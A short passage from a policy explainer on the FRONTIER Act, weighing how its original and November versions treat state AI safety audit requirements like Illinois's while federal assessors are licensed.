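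The original FRONTIER Act would block state audit requirements, including Illinois's. If Congress passed that version and the federal government was slow to license any IVOs, the largest labs would still face the annual compliance audit, but nobody would judge whether their safety plans were good enough. Trahan's November version would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Congress could also keep state audit rules in force until the first federal assessments are complete.
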